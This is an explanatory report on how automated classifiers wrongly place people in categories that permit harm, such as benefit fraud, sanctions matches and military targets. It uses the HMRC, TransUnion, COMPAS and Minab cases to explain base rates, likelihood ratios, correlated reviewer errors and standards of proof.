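# Automated classifiers that decide who may be harmed: fraud suspects, sanctions matches and military targets

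## Categories that permit harm and how software assigns people to them

Governments, companies and armed forces sort people and places into categories, some of which carry a penalty. A benefits agency may stop paying a claimant who has committed fraud. A bank must not do business with anyone on a government's sanctions list. An army may attack a building that serves the enemy's military effort. Software now does much of this sorting, or selects cases for a person to review. It sometimes puts people in a category where they don't belong, and they then suffer the penalty.

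Between August and October 2025, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, suspended the Child Benefit of 23,794 claimants because airline data suggested that they had moved abroad. HMRC later confirmed that 59 percent of them qualified for the money, according to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog.

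In February 2011 a Nissan dealership in California refused to sell a car to Sergio Ramirez. His credit report, from the agency TransUnion, carried an alert that his name matched one on the US Treasury's list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. Ramirez shared only a first and last name with someone on the list, as the US Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) recounts.

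On 28 February 2026 missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 165 people, most of them children. The US Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as part of a naval base, though it had been a school for about a decade. This account comes from Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis that relies on press reports of a preliminary US military inquiry.

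In each case an organisation did something to a person or a place that it could not have justified without the category. In this report, a *harm-licensing category* is one that makes it permissible to harm its members because they belong to it. The term is not an established one. These categories differ in how much choice they leave. The law of war permits an attack on a military target but does not require one. US law makes it generally unlawful to do business with a listed person, so a car dealer who believes the alert has little choice but to refuse the sale. In the HMRC operation the harm could be automatic, because a claimant who did not answer the letter within a month lost the benefit.

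The organisation may harm only actual members of the category, but in practice it harms the people it identifies as members. How far those two groups overlap depends on the records, the software and the people who check its output.

### Conduct, identity and status

Fraud is a category of conduct. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026), a law article on fraud detection in US welfare programs, defines it as intentional misrepresentation or omission to obtain benefits for which a person is not eligible. An accuser therefore has to show both that the payment was wrong and that the claimant meant to mislead, and databases are much better evidence of the first. Michigan's automated unemployment system, MiDAS, accused more than 40,000 people over two years without any human involvement, and Gilman lists among its flaws that it did not distinguish fraud from innocent mistakes. HMRC's travel data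 could not show intent either. At most, they were evidence of whether a claimant still lived in the UK. HMRC reported the claims it rejected as "fraudulent or incorrect", in a single figure that combined people who had lied with people who had forgotten to report that they had moved.

Sanctions screening software checks whether a customer is someone officials have already put on a list. It does not assess the customer's behaviour or whether the listed person deserved to be listed. A date of birth is often enough to confirm or rule out a match, but TransUnion used to compare only first and last names.

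The error at Minab concerned a building's status, not a culprit's identity, and the missiles hit the building planners had aimed at. Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The United States has not joined the protocol, but Just Security notes that lawyers widely treat the provision as binding custom. The definition's closing phrase matters because a building can lose its military status, as when a barracks becomes a school, whereas a past fraud remains a fraud. The protocol therefore presumes, in cases of doubt, that a building normally used for civilian purposes is civilian, and it requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible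 to verify the target.

People can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. An overpayment shows that somebody received money without qualifying for it, which is a fact about status. An agency that treats the overpayment as proof of fraud has skipped the question of conduct. Similarly, correct coordinates establish a building's identity but not its present use.

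### From definition to consequence

Six steps lead from the category to the harm: a definition, records, a score, a threshold, a review and a consequence. Errors can occur at each step.

The legal definition usually refers to something that software cannot observe. A Child Benefit claimant must, broadly, be present and ordinarily resident in the UK. Flight records do not show whether someone meets that test, so HMRC began with a proxy. The Home Office, which holds the travel data, picked out claimants who seemed to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or longer. HMRC then had to use a separate check to remove people such as civil servants posted overseas by the government, who may be away for years and still qualify.

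The software then works from records, which can be wrong or old. The passenger data included people who had booked a trip and cancelled it. In the 2025 operation, the data covered only flights, so a claimant who flew out and came home by ferry seemed never to have returned. Sometimes a correct record exists but does not reach the people who need it. An analyst flagged changes at the Minab site in 2019, but the military's systems did not exchange the information, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a summary of reporting by the Los Angeles Times.

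How software turns records into a score depends on the kind of search, and the philosopher Vincent Müller (2009) distinguished three kinds in *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?* Subject-based analysis starts from a known suspect and gathers more about that person. Matching compares records about identifiable people across databases, for instance to find people drawing a salary and social security at the same time. Pattern-based analysis weighs many factors to estimate the probability that a case belongs to the category. Programmers can write the pattern themselves or have the program derive it from a training set of known cases. Müller warned that the cases in a training set may share a feature unrelated to why they are suspects. *Classifier* here means any procedure that assigns a case to a category, from a name-matching rule to a language model.

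A classifier *flags* a case, marking it as belonging or possibly belonging to the category, when the case's score passes a *threshold*. A lower threshold flags more members of the category but also more non-members. Müller argued that the right threshold depends on the task. A bank looking for stolen cards can tolerate false alarms, while a spam filter that discards wanted mail is useless. A search for very rare and very dangerous people must above all avoid misses, so it will also flag innocent people, and a second step must then narrow the results. Rules without a numerical score have thresholds too. TransUnion set a low one by requiring the name to match but not the date of birth.

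Next, somebody may review the flag. MiDAS had no such step. HMRC told the auditors that its staff, not software, opened the enquiries and suspended the payments. That gives limited assurance, because staff need good evidence to decide well, and HMRC had dropped an early check of payroll records that could have shown that a claimant was still working in Britain.

One organisation often classifies a person and another acts on the result. TransUnion treated Ramirez's name as a "potential match", but a salesman told Ramirez that he was on a "terrorist list", without saying that the match was only potential.

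### Harm first or check first

In 2025 HMRC suspended the payment first and then wrote to ask for proof of residence, so eligible families had to wait for their money. Of the enquiries that ended in the families' favour, HMRC had completed 76 percent by mid-November 2025 and 93 percent by the end of December. When it restarted the operation in March 2026, it gave claimants a month to supply the proof before it suspended anything. It also improved the checks, but even with the same errors in the travel data, an eligible claimant who answered in time would have lost some hours to paperwork and no income.

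American constitutional law tends to require a check before a person is harmed. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court established a right to a hearing before the government reduces a person's benefits. Gilman considers these hearings vital but doubts that they can control automated systems, partly because of the systems' scale and partly because claimants cannot contest reasoning that nobody will disclose.

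The order also affects how many errors are acceptable. Müller's bank can tolerate false alarms because it only contacts the customer. If it cancelled the card and called the police, the same rate of false alarms would be unacceptable. A refused customer can return once the alert is gone, and a benefit can be backdated, though neither remedy undoes the harm done in the meantime. A missile strike can't be reversed, so all of the checking has to come before it.

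### Four outcomes and the meaning of "10 percent error"

Suppose that an agency screens 1,000 claims, of which 100 are fraudulent. The numbers are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Honest | 90 (false positives) | 810 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of the screened population that truly belongs to the category, here 100 in 1,000, or 10 percent. Reading along the rows gives two measures. *Sensitivity* is the share of true members whom the classifier flags, here 90 of 100, or 90 percent. The *false positive rate* is the share of non-members whom it flags, here 90 of 900, or 10 percent.

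Two other rates are calculated from the "Flagged" column. *Precision*, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct, here 90 of 180, or 50 percent. The *false discovery rate* is the share that are wrong. It equals one minus precision, so here it is also 50 percent.

A vendor could truthfully advertise this classifier as having a 10 percent error rate, since it flags 10 percent of honest claimants and misjudges 100 of the 1,000 claims overall. Yet half of the claims it flags are honest. The same phrase could also describe a classifier for which 10 percent of the flags are wrong, which would catch the same 90 frauds but wrongly flag 10 honest claimants instead of 90. The gap between the share of honest claimants flagged and the share of flags that are wrong widens as the category gets rarer. This follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability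 in light of new evidence.

The same confusion can arise with real figures. Before the 2025 rollout, HMRC correctly estimated that its enquiries would catch eligible claimants amounting to less than 1 percent of Child Benefit recipients. Some 14,000 eligible claimants temporarily lost their payments, which was about 0.2 percent of the 6.9 million families who receive the benefit but 59 percent of everyone HMRC suspended. For MiDAS, Gilman cites an audit that found 93 percent of the accusations wrong. That is a false discovery rate, so it doesn't show what share of Michigan's honest claimants the system accused.

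Some published figures fit neither measure. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reported that Maven, the US military's AI targeting system, was roughly 60 percent accurate, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. The errors could be tanks that the system missed or tractors that it mistook for tanks, and only the second kind puts a farmer in danger.

### What the evidence can establish

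Researchers can calculate what follows from a given base rate and error rate, but someone still has to measure those rates. In experiments on human reviewers and tests of language models, researchers know the right answers and can change one condition at a time, but the decisions don't affect whether a real family gets paid.

Audits cover many real decisions and are the best source on precision. They are much less useful for measuring sensitivity, since agencies investigate the cases they flagged and seldom the ones they let through. Audits also rely on the agency's own standard for a correct decision. HMRC began letting claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which the National Audit Office thinks probably lowered the standard of proof, so the 59 percent may include some people who did not qualify. It may also exclude some eligible people who never answered the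 letter.

Court records contain facts that an opponent had good reason to contest. In the TransUnion case, both sides agreed that 8,185 people had alerts in their files and that TransUnion had sent businesses the reports of 1,853 of them within a seven-month period. A false positive rate cannot be calculated from these numbers, because the lawsuit covered people with a grievance rather than everyone whose name the company screened.

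Official inquiries can obtain documents that nobody else can, but governments can delay or withhold the results, leaving journalists to rely on unnamed sources. Eleven days after the Minab strike, The New York Times (2026) reported the preliminary finding that officers had relied on outdated data. In July, a reconstruction by AP (2026) noted that there was still no final accounting, and Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, quoted a Pentagon official who called the investigation "ongoing". Death counts also differ, with Iranian officials saying more than 175 and a UN mission reporting 157. The role of software is less certain still. According to Just Security, officials had called an AI error unlikely. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes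 Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). When that article appeared in late October, the Pentagon had still not published its findings.

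## Why most flags are wrong when the category is rare

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply in terms of odds. If 1 percent of a population has committed fraud, the odds that a randomly chosen person is guilty are 1 to 99. Those are the *prior odds*. A flag multiplies them by the classifier's *likelihood ratio*, which is its sensitivity divided by its false positive rate. The result, the *posterior odds*, gives the odds that a flagged person is guilty:

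posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The rule follows from counting flags. True flags equal the number of guilty people times the sensitivity, and false flags equal the number of innocent people times the false positive rate. Dividing true flags by false flags gives the formula.

In an invented example, an agency screens one million people, of whom 1 percent are guilty, with a classifier that flags 90 percent of the guilty and 5 percent of the innocent. It flags 9,000 of the 10,000 guilty people and 49,500 of the 990,000 innocent ones, so only about 15 percent of its flags are correct. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 5, or 18. Multiplying the initial odds of guilt, 1 to 99, by 18 gives odds of 18 to 99, or 2 correct flags for every 11 wrong ones.

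The classifier flags only 5 percent of innocent people, yet 85 percent of the people it flags are innocent. *Base-rate neglect* means judging a flag by the classifier's accuracy without considering how rare the category is. Statisticians call the courtroom version the prosecutor's fallacy.

Each row after the first changes one number in the example:

| | Guilty people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Precision |
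|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| Base rate of 0.1 percent | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| False positive rate of 0.5 percent | 9,000 | 4,950 | 65% |
| Sensitivity of 100 percent | 10,000 | 49,500 | 17% |

When fraud becomes ten times rarer, the number of false flags barely changes, because almost everyone was already innocent. Catching every guilty person would also do little to raise the share of flags that are correct. That share depends mostly on how the false positive rate compares with the base rate. Roughly speaking, if the false positive rate is higher, most flags are wrong.

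Screening can also become less precise because it works. *On the formalism of the screening paradox*, a mathematical paper on medical tests, describes how successful screening and treatment make a disease rarer, so that a larger share of later positive results are false. A fraud check that deters fraud would likewise increase the share of its later flags that are wrong.

### How strong a flag has to be

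The formula also works backwards, from the precision an agency wants to the likelihood ratio it needs. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, did this for the tools that American courts use to assess defendants before trial. A "high-risk" flag can influence whether a judge detains someone who has not been convicted. If π is the base rate and α the desired precision, the likelihood ratio (LR) must satisfy

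LR ≥ [α / (1 − α)] × [(1 − π) / π]

The proof takes one step: a precision of α means posterior odds of α to 1 − α, and dividing those by the prior odds leaves the likelihood ratio. Pollanen tabulated the likelihood ratios that different base rates require:

| Desired precision | Base rate of 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 33 | 16.3 | 10.8 | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 99 | 49 | 32.3 | 19 | 9.0 |
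| 75% | 297 | 147 | 97 | 57 | 27 |
| 90% | 891 | 441 | 291 | 171 | 81 |

In most US jurisdictions, police re-arrest between 2 and 5 percent of released defendants for a violent felony before trial. At 3 percent, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 for half of its flags to be correct, meaning it must be about 32 times as likely to flag a defendant who will be re-arrested for a violent felony as one who won't. Pollanen estimates that existing tools have ratios between 2 and 6. The same requirement applies to any method of flagging people, including a judge's intuition.

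Developers usually publish a different statistic, the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the category scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Pollanen cites a review of 19 instruments that found a median AUC of 0.68 for violent reoffending. The AUC does not depend on the base rate, so it doesn't measure how often a flag is right. Pollanen estimates that if a tool has an AUC of 0.70, about 70 percent of its flags are right when half the population belongs to the category, and about 10 percent are right when 3 percent does.

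The bound is exact, so its result is only as accurate as the numbers put into it. A tool's likelihood ratio depends on its threshold, and a stricter threshold usually raises it. Pollanen accepts this but argues that a threshold strict enough to reach 50 percent precision would flag very few people and miss most of those who go on to offend.

The base rate is uncertain too, because it comes from defendants whom judges released. If judges detain the most dangerous people, the rate among all defendants is higher and the required likelihood ratio is smaller. This would mean the requirement is overstated, although Pollanen describes the analysis as conservative on this point. Only a large correction would matter, because doubling the base rate to 6 percent still leaves a required ratio of about 16.

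A likelihood ratio measured in one population may not hold in another. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* includes a model in which a disease becomes rarer because the whole population gets healthier. As this happens, the likelihood ratio of a positive test rises, varying tenfold across the model's range. Precision in a low-risk population could therefore be higher than projected from a high-risk one.

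### The COMPAS figures

Pollanen projected how often COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10, would be right if violence were rarer. The data came from the news organisation ProPublica, which had obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and matched them with later arrests. The tool's "high risk" label for violence flagged 39.6 percent of the defendants who were later arrested for a violent offence and 9.2 percent of those who were not, a likelihood ratio of 4.3. The base rate was 17.3 percent, and 47 percent of the flags were correct. Pollanen calculates that with the same likelihood ratio and a base rate of 3 percent, 12 percent of the flags would be correct.

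The score threshold for a flag greatly affects how often flags are right. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted both medium and high scores as flags. With that lower threshold, the likelihood ratio for violent reoffending was only 1.89 and the precision was 20 percent.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) also found an error in the data. ProPublica meant to follow each defendant for two years, but it dropped people with less than two years of data only if they had not reoffended. Its file on all reoffending therefore included 998 too many reoffenders. Removing them lowers the base rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent and the precision from 61 to 52 percent, but the likelihood ratio stays at about 1.94. Barenstein reports the same error in the file on violent crime, so Pollanen's base rate of 17.3 percent and precision of 47 percent are probably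 too high, while the likelihood ratio of 4.3 should be roughly right.

### Why recalibrating the scores does not help

When a tool predicts poorly, developers often recalibrate it, which means rescaling its scores to match the frequencies observed in practice. If only 12 percent of people with a score of 8 go on to offend, the tool can show "12 percent" instead of "8". The percentage represents the risk more accurately and may stop a judge from reading too much into the score.

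Recalibration does not make the flags any more accurate. Pollanen proves that a rescaling which keeps everyone in the same order also keeps the same people above the corresponding threshold, so the tool's sensitivity, false positive rate and likelihood ratio do not change. Some methods of recalibration give the same new score to people whose old scores differed, which removes some of the possible thresholds but creates no better ones.

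The theorem applies only to rescaling everyone's scores in the same way. New evidence could still bring gains, and so could rescaling each group's scores differently, which can change who ranks above whom.

### How heavier surveillance lowers precision

Some people's records are less informative than others'. Pollanen models two groups that offend at the same rate. Each person's file contains yes-or-no risk markers, such as a past arrest or a missed court date, and the classifier flags anyone who has enough of them. Each marker is equally common among guilty people in both groups. But police watch one group more closely, so its innocent members collect more markers.

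Those innocent people are then more likely to reach any threshold, while guilty people are equally likely to reach it in both groups. The heavily policed group therefore has a higher false positive rate with the same sensitivity, so its likelihood ratio and precision are lower. Pollanen calls this limit the *surveillance ceiling*. An agency could require more markers before flagging someone from the heavily policed group, but it would then miss more of that group's offenders.

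Pollanen's worked example uses ten moderately correlated markers and a base rate of 3 percent:

| | Less policed group | More policed group |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent people who have a given marker | 15% | 35% |
| Sensitivity | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| False positive rate | 1.1% | 14.8% |
| Likelihood ratio | 56.7 | 4.2 |
| Precision | 64% | 11% |

A little more than twice as many markers produces about thirteen times as many false positives. The model assumes, among other things, that the markers are independent and that the threshold is a fixed share of them. Under these assumptions, the ratio between the two false positive rates grows exponentially as the agency adds markers.

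The assumption that markers are equally common among guilty people in both groups is questionable, because heavier policing should add markers to their files too. When Pollanen makes each marker about 10 percent more common among the guilty in the more policed group, the gap in precision narrows from sixfold to fivefold. The result also applies more directly to tools that count markers than to tools that weigh or combine them in complicated ways.

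To check the prediction that false positive rates rise faster than the number of risk factors, Pollanen compared black and white defendants in the COMPAS data. Black defendants had 1.8 times as many risk factors on average, and their false positive rate for violence was 2.9 times as high (14.2 percent against 4.9 percent). This fits the prediction but does not isolate the cause, as Pollanen acknowledges.

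ProPublica's table for violent reoffending shows how far the real groups depart from the model. COMPAS flagged 62 percent of black reoffenders and 37 percent of white ones, and its scores tended to be higher for black defendants whether or not they reoffended. The likelihood ratio was lower for black defendants, at 1.62 against 2.03, as the model predicts. But precision was slightly higher, at 21 percent against 17, because their recorded rate of violent reoffending was also higher. That rate is based on arrests, which depend partly on where the police look.

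### Coincidences in large searches

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) shows how comparing more information and requiring more matches can fail to make an agency's flags more reliable. Suppose a system checks 1,000 attributes, such as places visited and payments made, and flags anyone who matches a suspicious profile on at least 15 of them. An innocent person has a 0.5 percent chance of matching on any given attribute.

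The system flags anyone who matches any 15 of 1,000 attributes. An innocent person has about a 3 in 10³⁵ chance of matching a particular 15 chosen in advance, but there are about 7 × 10³² ways to choose 15. Innocent people match five attributes on average, and the number of matches approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events. Each innocent person therefore has about a 0.0226 percent chance of matching at least 15, which would produce about 226 false alerts in a city of one million. If the city also contained ten real targets and the system found them all, about 4 percent of its alerts would be correct.

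The number of false alerts rises steeply with the amount of data. If the agency doubles the attributes to 2,000 and leaves the threshold at 15, the same formula gives about 83,000 false alerts. People who leave more traces are at greater risk for the same reason. Pollanen compares two neighbourhoods of 100,000 people each under a rule that flags anyone who matches at least 3 of 100 attributes. Residents have a 0.5 percent chance of matching each attribute in the first neighbourhood and a 2 percent chance in the second. The rule wrongly flags about 1,400 people in the first and 32,300 in the second.

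Pollanen's conclusion that no adjustment of the threshold can prevent failure beyond a certain scale is too strong as a general claim. If the agency doubles the threshold along with the data, to 30 matches out of 2,000, the formula gives fewer than one false alert per million people. But this calculation treats the attributes as independent, and someone who visits a place usually visits its surroundings too. Pollanen roughly estimates that tracking people across 10,000 small areas of a city may provide only as much information as about 64 independent observations. A stricter threshold may also miss the real targets, and the model does not predict how many attributes they match.

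Pollanen had no data from a working surveillance system, but tested the formula on census records of 30,162 people, using 15 traits such as self-employment and high income. A rule requiring five matches flagged 13.8 percent of the people rather than the predicted 10 percent, because the traits tend to occur together.

A match from a large search can still be strong evidence if coincidental matches are rare enough. The chance that two unrelated people share a standard DNA profile is around one in a trillion, so a search of a million profiles should have about a one-in-a-million chance of producing a coincidental match. A match is therefore strong evidence even though the prior odds for any one person are tiny.

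### When a second check helps

A second check works by the same rule, with the posterior odds from the flag as its prior odds. In the example of one million people, the odds that a flagged person is guilty are 2 to 11. Suppose a reviewer then confirms 90 percent of the guilty people among those flagged and 9 percent of the innocent. This check has a likelihood ratio of 10, so it raises the odds to 20 to 11, or a precision of about 65 percent. The number of innocent people still under suspicion falls from 49,500 to 4,455, but the reviewer lets another 900 guilty people go.

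Doctors rely on repeated testing when a disease is rare. *Type 1 diabetes risk factors, risk prediction and presymptomatic detection*, a guide to screening, explains that when 3 people in 1,000 have a disease, a test can produce more false positives than true ones, and it recommends several tests in sequence. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* (Balayla, 2022) gives a formula for how many positive results are needed to reach a desired precision, meaning the share of positives that are correct. The number is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio required for that precision, divided by the logarithm of the test's own likelihood ratio and rounded up. With a base rate of 1 percent and a likelihood ratio of 18, it takes three positive results to reach 95 percent precision.

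The formula assumes that the results are independent. Balayla warns that repeating a test under the same conditions, perhaps with the same person interpreting it, may violate that assumption. A different kind of test is better. In the extreme case, a reviewer who rereads the data behind each flag and interprets them as the classifier did will confirm every flag, whether the person is guilty or innocent. This check has a likelihood ratio of 1, so precision stays at 15 percent. A reviewer helps only by noticing that the classifier misread the data or by consulting another source. The payroll check that HMRC dropped would have been another source, because it did not depend on flight records.

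Most checks fall somewhere between independence and repetition. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use an exact formula for how often two checkers make the same mistake. If their false positive rates are q₁ and q₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

joint false positive rate = q₁q₂ + ρ √[q₁(1 − q₁) q₂(1 − q₂)]

If two checkers have error rates of 10 and 5 percent, both will wrongly accept 0.5 percent of false claims when their errors are independent, but may accept as many as 5 percent when their errors overlap completely. In the fraud example, a correlation of just 0.25 would leave about 19,900 innocent people under suspicion instead of 4,455. Even if the reviewer still confirmed 90 percent of the guilty, precision after the check would be about 29 percent instead of 65 percent.

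A correlation of 0.25 is realistic, at least for language models. Gorbett and colleagues found roughly that correlation, on average, between pairs of models judging the same factual statements. Pairing models from different families made little difference to how many false statements both accepted.

Adding more models may not help much. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors overlapped so much that together they provided about as much information as two independent voters. On one dataset, even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. Some of these models are now well out of date, but more accurate models may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that their errors are more strongly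 correlated.

### Flags as a reason to investigate

An agency may object that it uses a flag only to open an investigation, not to punish anyone. A precision of 15 percent can be very useful for that purpose. In the example, investigators would have to examine about 900,000 people at random to find 9,000 guilty ones, but only 58,500 with the classifier.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what the investigation does to the 49,500 innocent people flagged. If staff quietly consult another database, those people may lose only some privacy. If each must spend five hours finding documents, innocent people lose about 27 hours for every guilty person the agency flags. If the agency stops their benefits until they reply, as HMRC did in 2025, they suffer much of the penalty before anyone has established whether they did anything wrong. Pretrial detention is an even clearer case. Pollanen calculates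 that, at a base rate of 3 percent and a likelihood ratio of 4, a court that detained everyone flagged would hold nine people for each violent offence it prevented, even if detention always worked.

The objection also assumes that the investigation will find the agency's mistakes. In the fraud example, the investigation would have to be about 105 times as likely to confirm a guilty person as an innocent one (a likelihood ratio of about 105) for 95 percent of the people finally accused to be guilty. If it confirmed 90 percent of the guilty people flagged, it would have to clear more than 99 percent of the innocent ones.

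## How sure a decision-maker must be before harm is allowed

Investigation reduces doubt but rarely removes it, so a decision-maker also needs a rule for how much doubt is acceptable. Decision theory derives one from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let C_fp be the cost of harming a non-member (a false positive), C_fn the cost of sparing a member (a false negative), and p the probability that the person is a member. Harming the person is a mistake only if they are a non-member, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fp. Sparing them has an expected cost of p × C_fn. Harm is the less costly choice only if

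(1 − p) × C_fp < p × C_fn

which rearranges to

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

If harming a non-member is as bad as sparing a member, the decision-maker must be more than 50 percent sure that a person is a member before harm is allowed. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 90 percent.

Under the same rule, anyone who goes ahead despite a 10 percent chance of error is treating wrongly harming someone as at most nine times as bad as wrongly sparing someone. If they thought it twenty times as bad, they would need to be more than 95 percent sure. Lavender, a system the Israeli army used to list suspected militants in Gaza, reportedly had a 10 percent error rate.

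### Putting a price on each mistake

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) applies the rule to a bank that must approve or refuse card payments. The bank earns 2 percent of a legitimate payment and loses the full amount of a fraudulent one. Refusing an honest customer costs it $20 because the customer is annoyed, and refusing a fraudster is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15 percent, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4 percent. Most of the customers it refuses at the 4 percent threshold will be honest, but each loses little.

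The same arithmetic can justify serious harm on very weak evidence. If an agency treats missing a terrorist as 10,000 times worse than wrongly detaining a traveller, the formula allows it to detain anyone with a 0.01 percent chance of being a terrorist. The formula has no minimum probability, so the threshold depends on who decides how bad each error is and whether they count the harm to the traveller in full.

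Decision-makers can also easily count a cost twice. A benefits agency would do this if it counted £1,000 paid to a fraudster as a loss and the same £1,000, when withheld, as a gain. This would double the apparent cost of sparing a fraudster. If sparing a fraudster and refusing an innocent claimant were equally bad, the error would lower the threshold for refusing payment from a 50 percent probability of fraud to 33 percent. Elkan found an inconsistency of this general kind in the published costs for a well-known dataset on German loan applicants, which measured outcomes from different baselines.

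The simple formula assumes that correct decisions do no harm, but Elkan's general version does not. Stopping a real fraudster's benefits may leave children short of food. If that harm is half as bad as letting the fraud continue, stopping the benefits does half as much net good as the simple formula assumes, and a threshold of 90 percent rises to about 95.

### The cases just above the threshold

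A 90 percent threshold applies to each decision, so an agency does not meet it merely because 90 percent of its flags are correct. That figure is an average of strong cases and weak ones. Suppose the agency flags 1,000 people. The evidence against 800 of them is strong, and 97 percent of those (776 people) are guilty. The other 200 scored only just high enough to be flagged, and 62 percent of them (124 people) are guilty. In total, 900 of the 1,000 are guilty, but the 200 weaker cases fall well short of the threshold.

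Of the 100 innocent people, 76 are among the 200 borderline cases. If the agency harms everyone in that group, it treats wrongful harm as at most 1.6 times as bad as a wrongful escape, although its average precision suggests a ratio of nine. It can discover this only by measuring the precision of its weakest flags separately. The published error rates for HMRC and MiDAS don't show this precision because they are averages over all the cases each system acted on.

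The agency also needs calibrated scores, meaning that nine in ten people with a score of 90 percent are guilty. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, part of the documentation for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, warns that the cost formula gives the right threshold only if the model is calibrated and the data are representative. Developers often train a fraud classifier on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest claims, because fraud is otherwise too rare to learn from. Elkan gives a formula for correcting the scores afterwards, without which the agency doesn't know how much doubt it is accepting. If 1 percent of real claims are fraudulent, a score of 90 percent from such a classifier corresponds to a probability of about 8 percent.

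### Standards of proof in court

Courts must also decide how sure to be, and they seldom express the threshold as a number. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, explains the difference between civil and criminal standards of proof by how bad society considers each kind of mistake. Society considers punishing an innocent defendant much worse than letting a guilty one go, but considers making the wrong person pay in a civil suit only slightly worse than leaving a victim uncompensated. American law also has an intermediate standard, clear and convincing evidence, for some civil cases with grave consequences, such as committing someone to a psychiatric hospital against their will.

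If each standard were a probability, the cost formula would show what it implies. The second and third standards have no official number, so the figures for them are illustrations.

| Standard | Probability required | How many times worse wrongful harm is than a wrongful escape |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of probabilities | Over 50% | 1 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 75% | 3 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 95% | 19 |

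Judges disagree about how probable guilt must be to meet the standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt." Thomson cites a 1969 survey in which almost a third of the judges said 100 percent, while more than two-thirds said 95 percent or less. Taken literally, a 100 percent requirement would rule out convicting anyone on fallible evidence.

All of these standards are hard to meet when the category is rare. If 1 percent of claimants commit fraud, a 95 percent probability of fraud requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,881, about a hundred times that of the hypothetical fraud classifier in the previous section.

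### Doubt in the law of war

Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Neither this rule nor Article 52's presumption about civilian buildings specifies how much doubt is enough to trigger it, and the Protocol gives no probability threshold.

Armies could hardly fight if any doubt ruled out an attack. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, it declared that Article 50 applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information. The United States, which never joined the protocol, went further. Its 2015 Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series of posts by military lawyers and scholars, recounts this position and quotes the manual's objection that such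 a presumption would demand more certainty than the realities of war allow.

The Pentagon reversed this position in July 2023. The revised manual recognises a presumption of civilian status in targeting decisions (Lawless, 2023, *2023 DoD Manual Revision*). Commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. When it announced the update, the Department of Defense said that commanders' decisions rest on good-faith assessments of that information.

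The revision did not specify how much doubt should lead a commander to presume civilian status. One contributor to Articles of War, who had advised commanders on targets, objected that doubt almost always exists in targeting operations. He or she argued that a lawyer cannot usefully tell a commander to presume civilian status without explaining how certain the commander must be to overcome the presumption. Michael Meier, another contributor, thought the presumption already reflected US practice, but Articles of War also published a post disputing that.

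Under the cost formula, the meaning of "indicates" determines how much worse it is to kill a civilian than to spare a combatant. If it means "makes more likely than not", the rule implies that killing a civilian is no worse. If it means 95 percent, the rule implies that killing a civilian is up to 19 times as bad. Both readings fit the word, and a commander can apply either in good faith.

The presumption that a building is civilian applies only when there is doubt, so it also fails when a wrong record gives no cause for doubt. An officer who saw the Minab school listed as part of a naval base may not have doubted that it was a military target. Civilians then depend on the protocol's separate duty to verify the target, since only a fresh look at the building would reveal the school.

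### Whether statistics alone are enough

Many philosophers and lawyers think that evidence that concerns only the group a person belongs to cannot justify harming that person, however high the probability. The argument so far has instead treated certainty as a matter of degree.

The standard example comes from Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A thousand people are watching a rodeo, but only 499 paid. No tickets were issued, and nobody can testify who climbed the fence. The organisers sue one spectator, A. The probability that A did not pay is 50.1 percent, enough to win on the balance of probabilities. The organisers could sue every other spectator on the same evidence and collect 1,000 admission fees, although 499 people had already paid. Cohen thought this absurdly unjust and concluded that courts do not, or should not, measure proof as a probability. A claimant needs a strong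 case, and the organisers have almost no case against A in particular.

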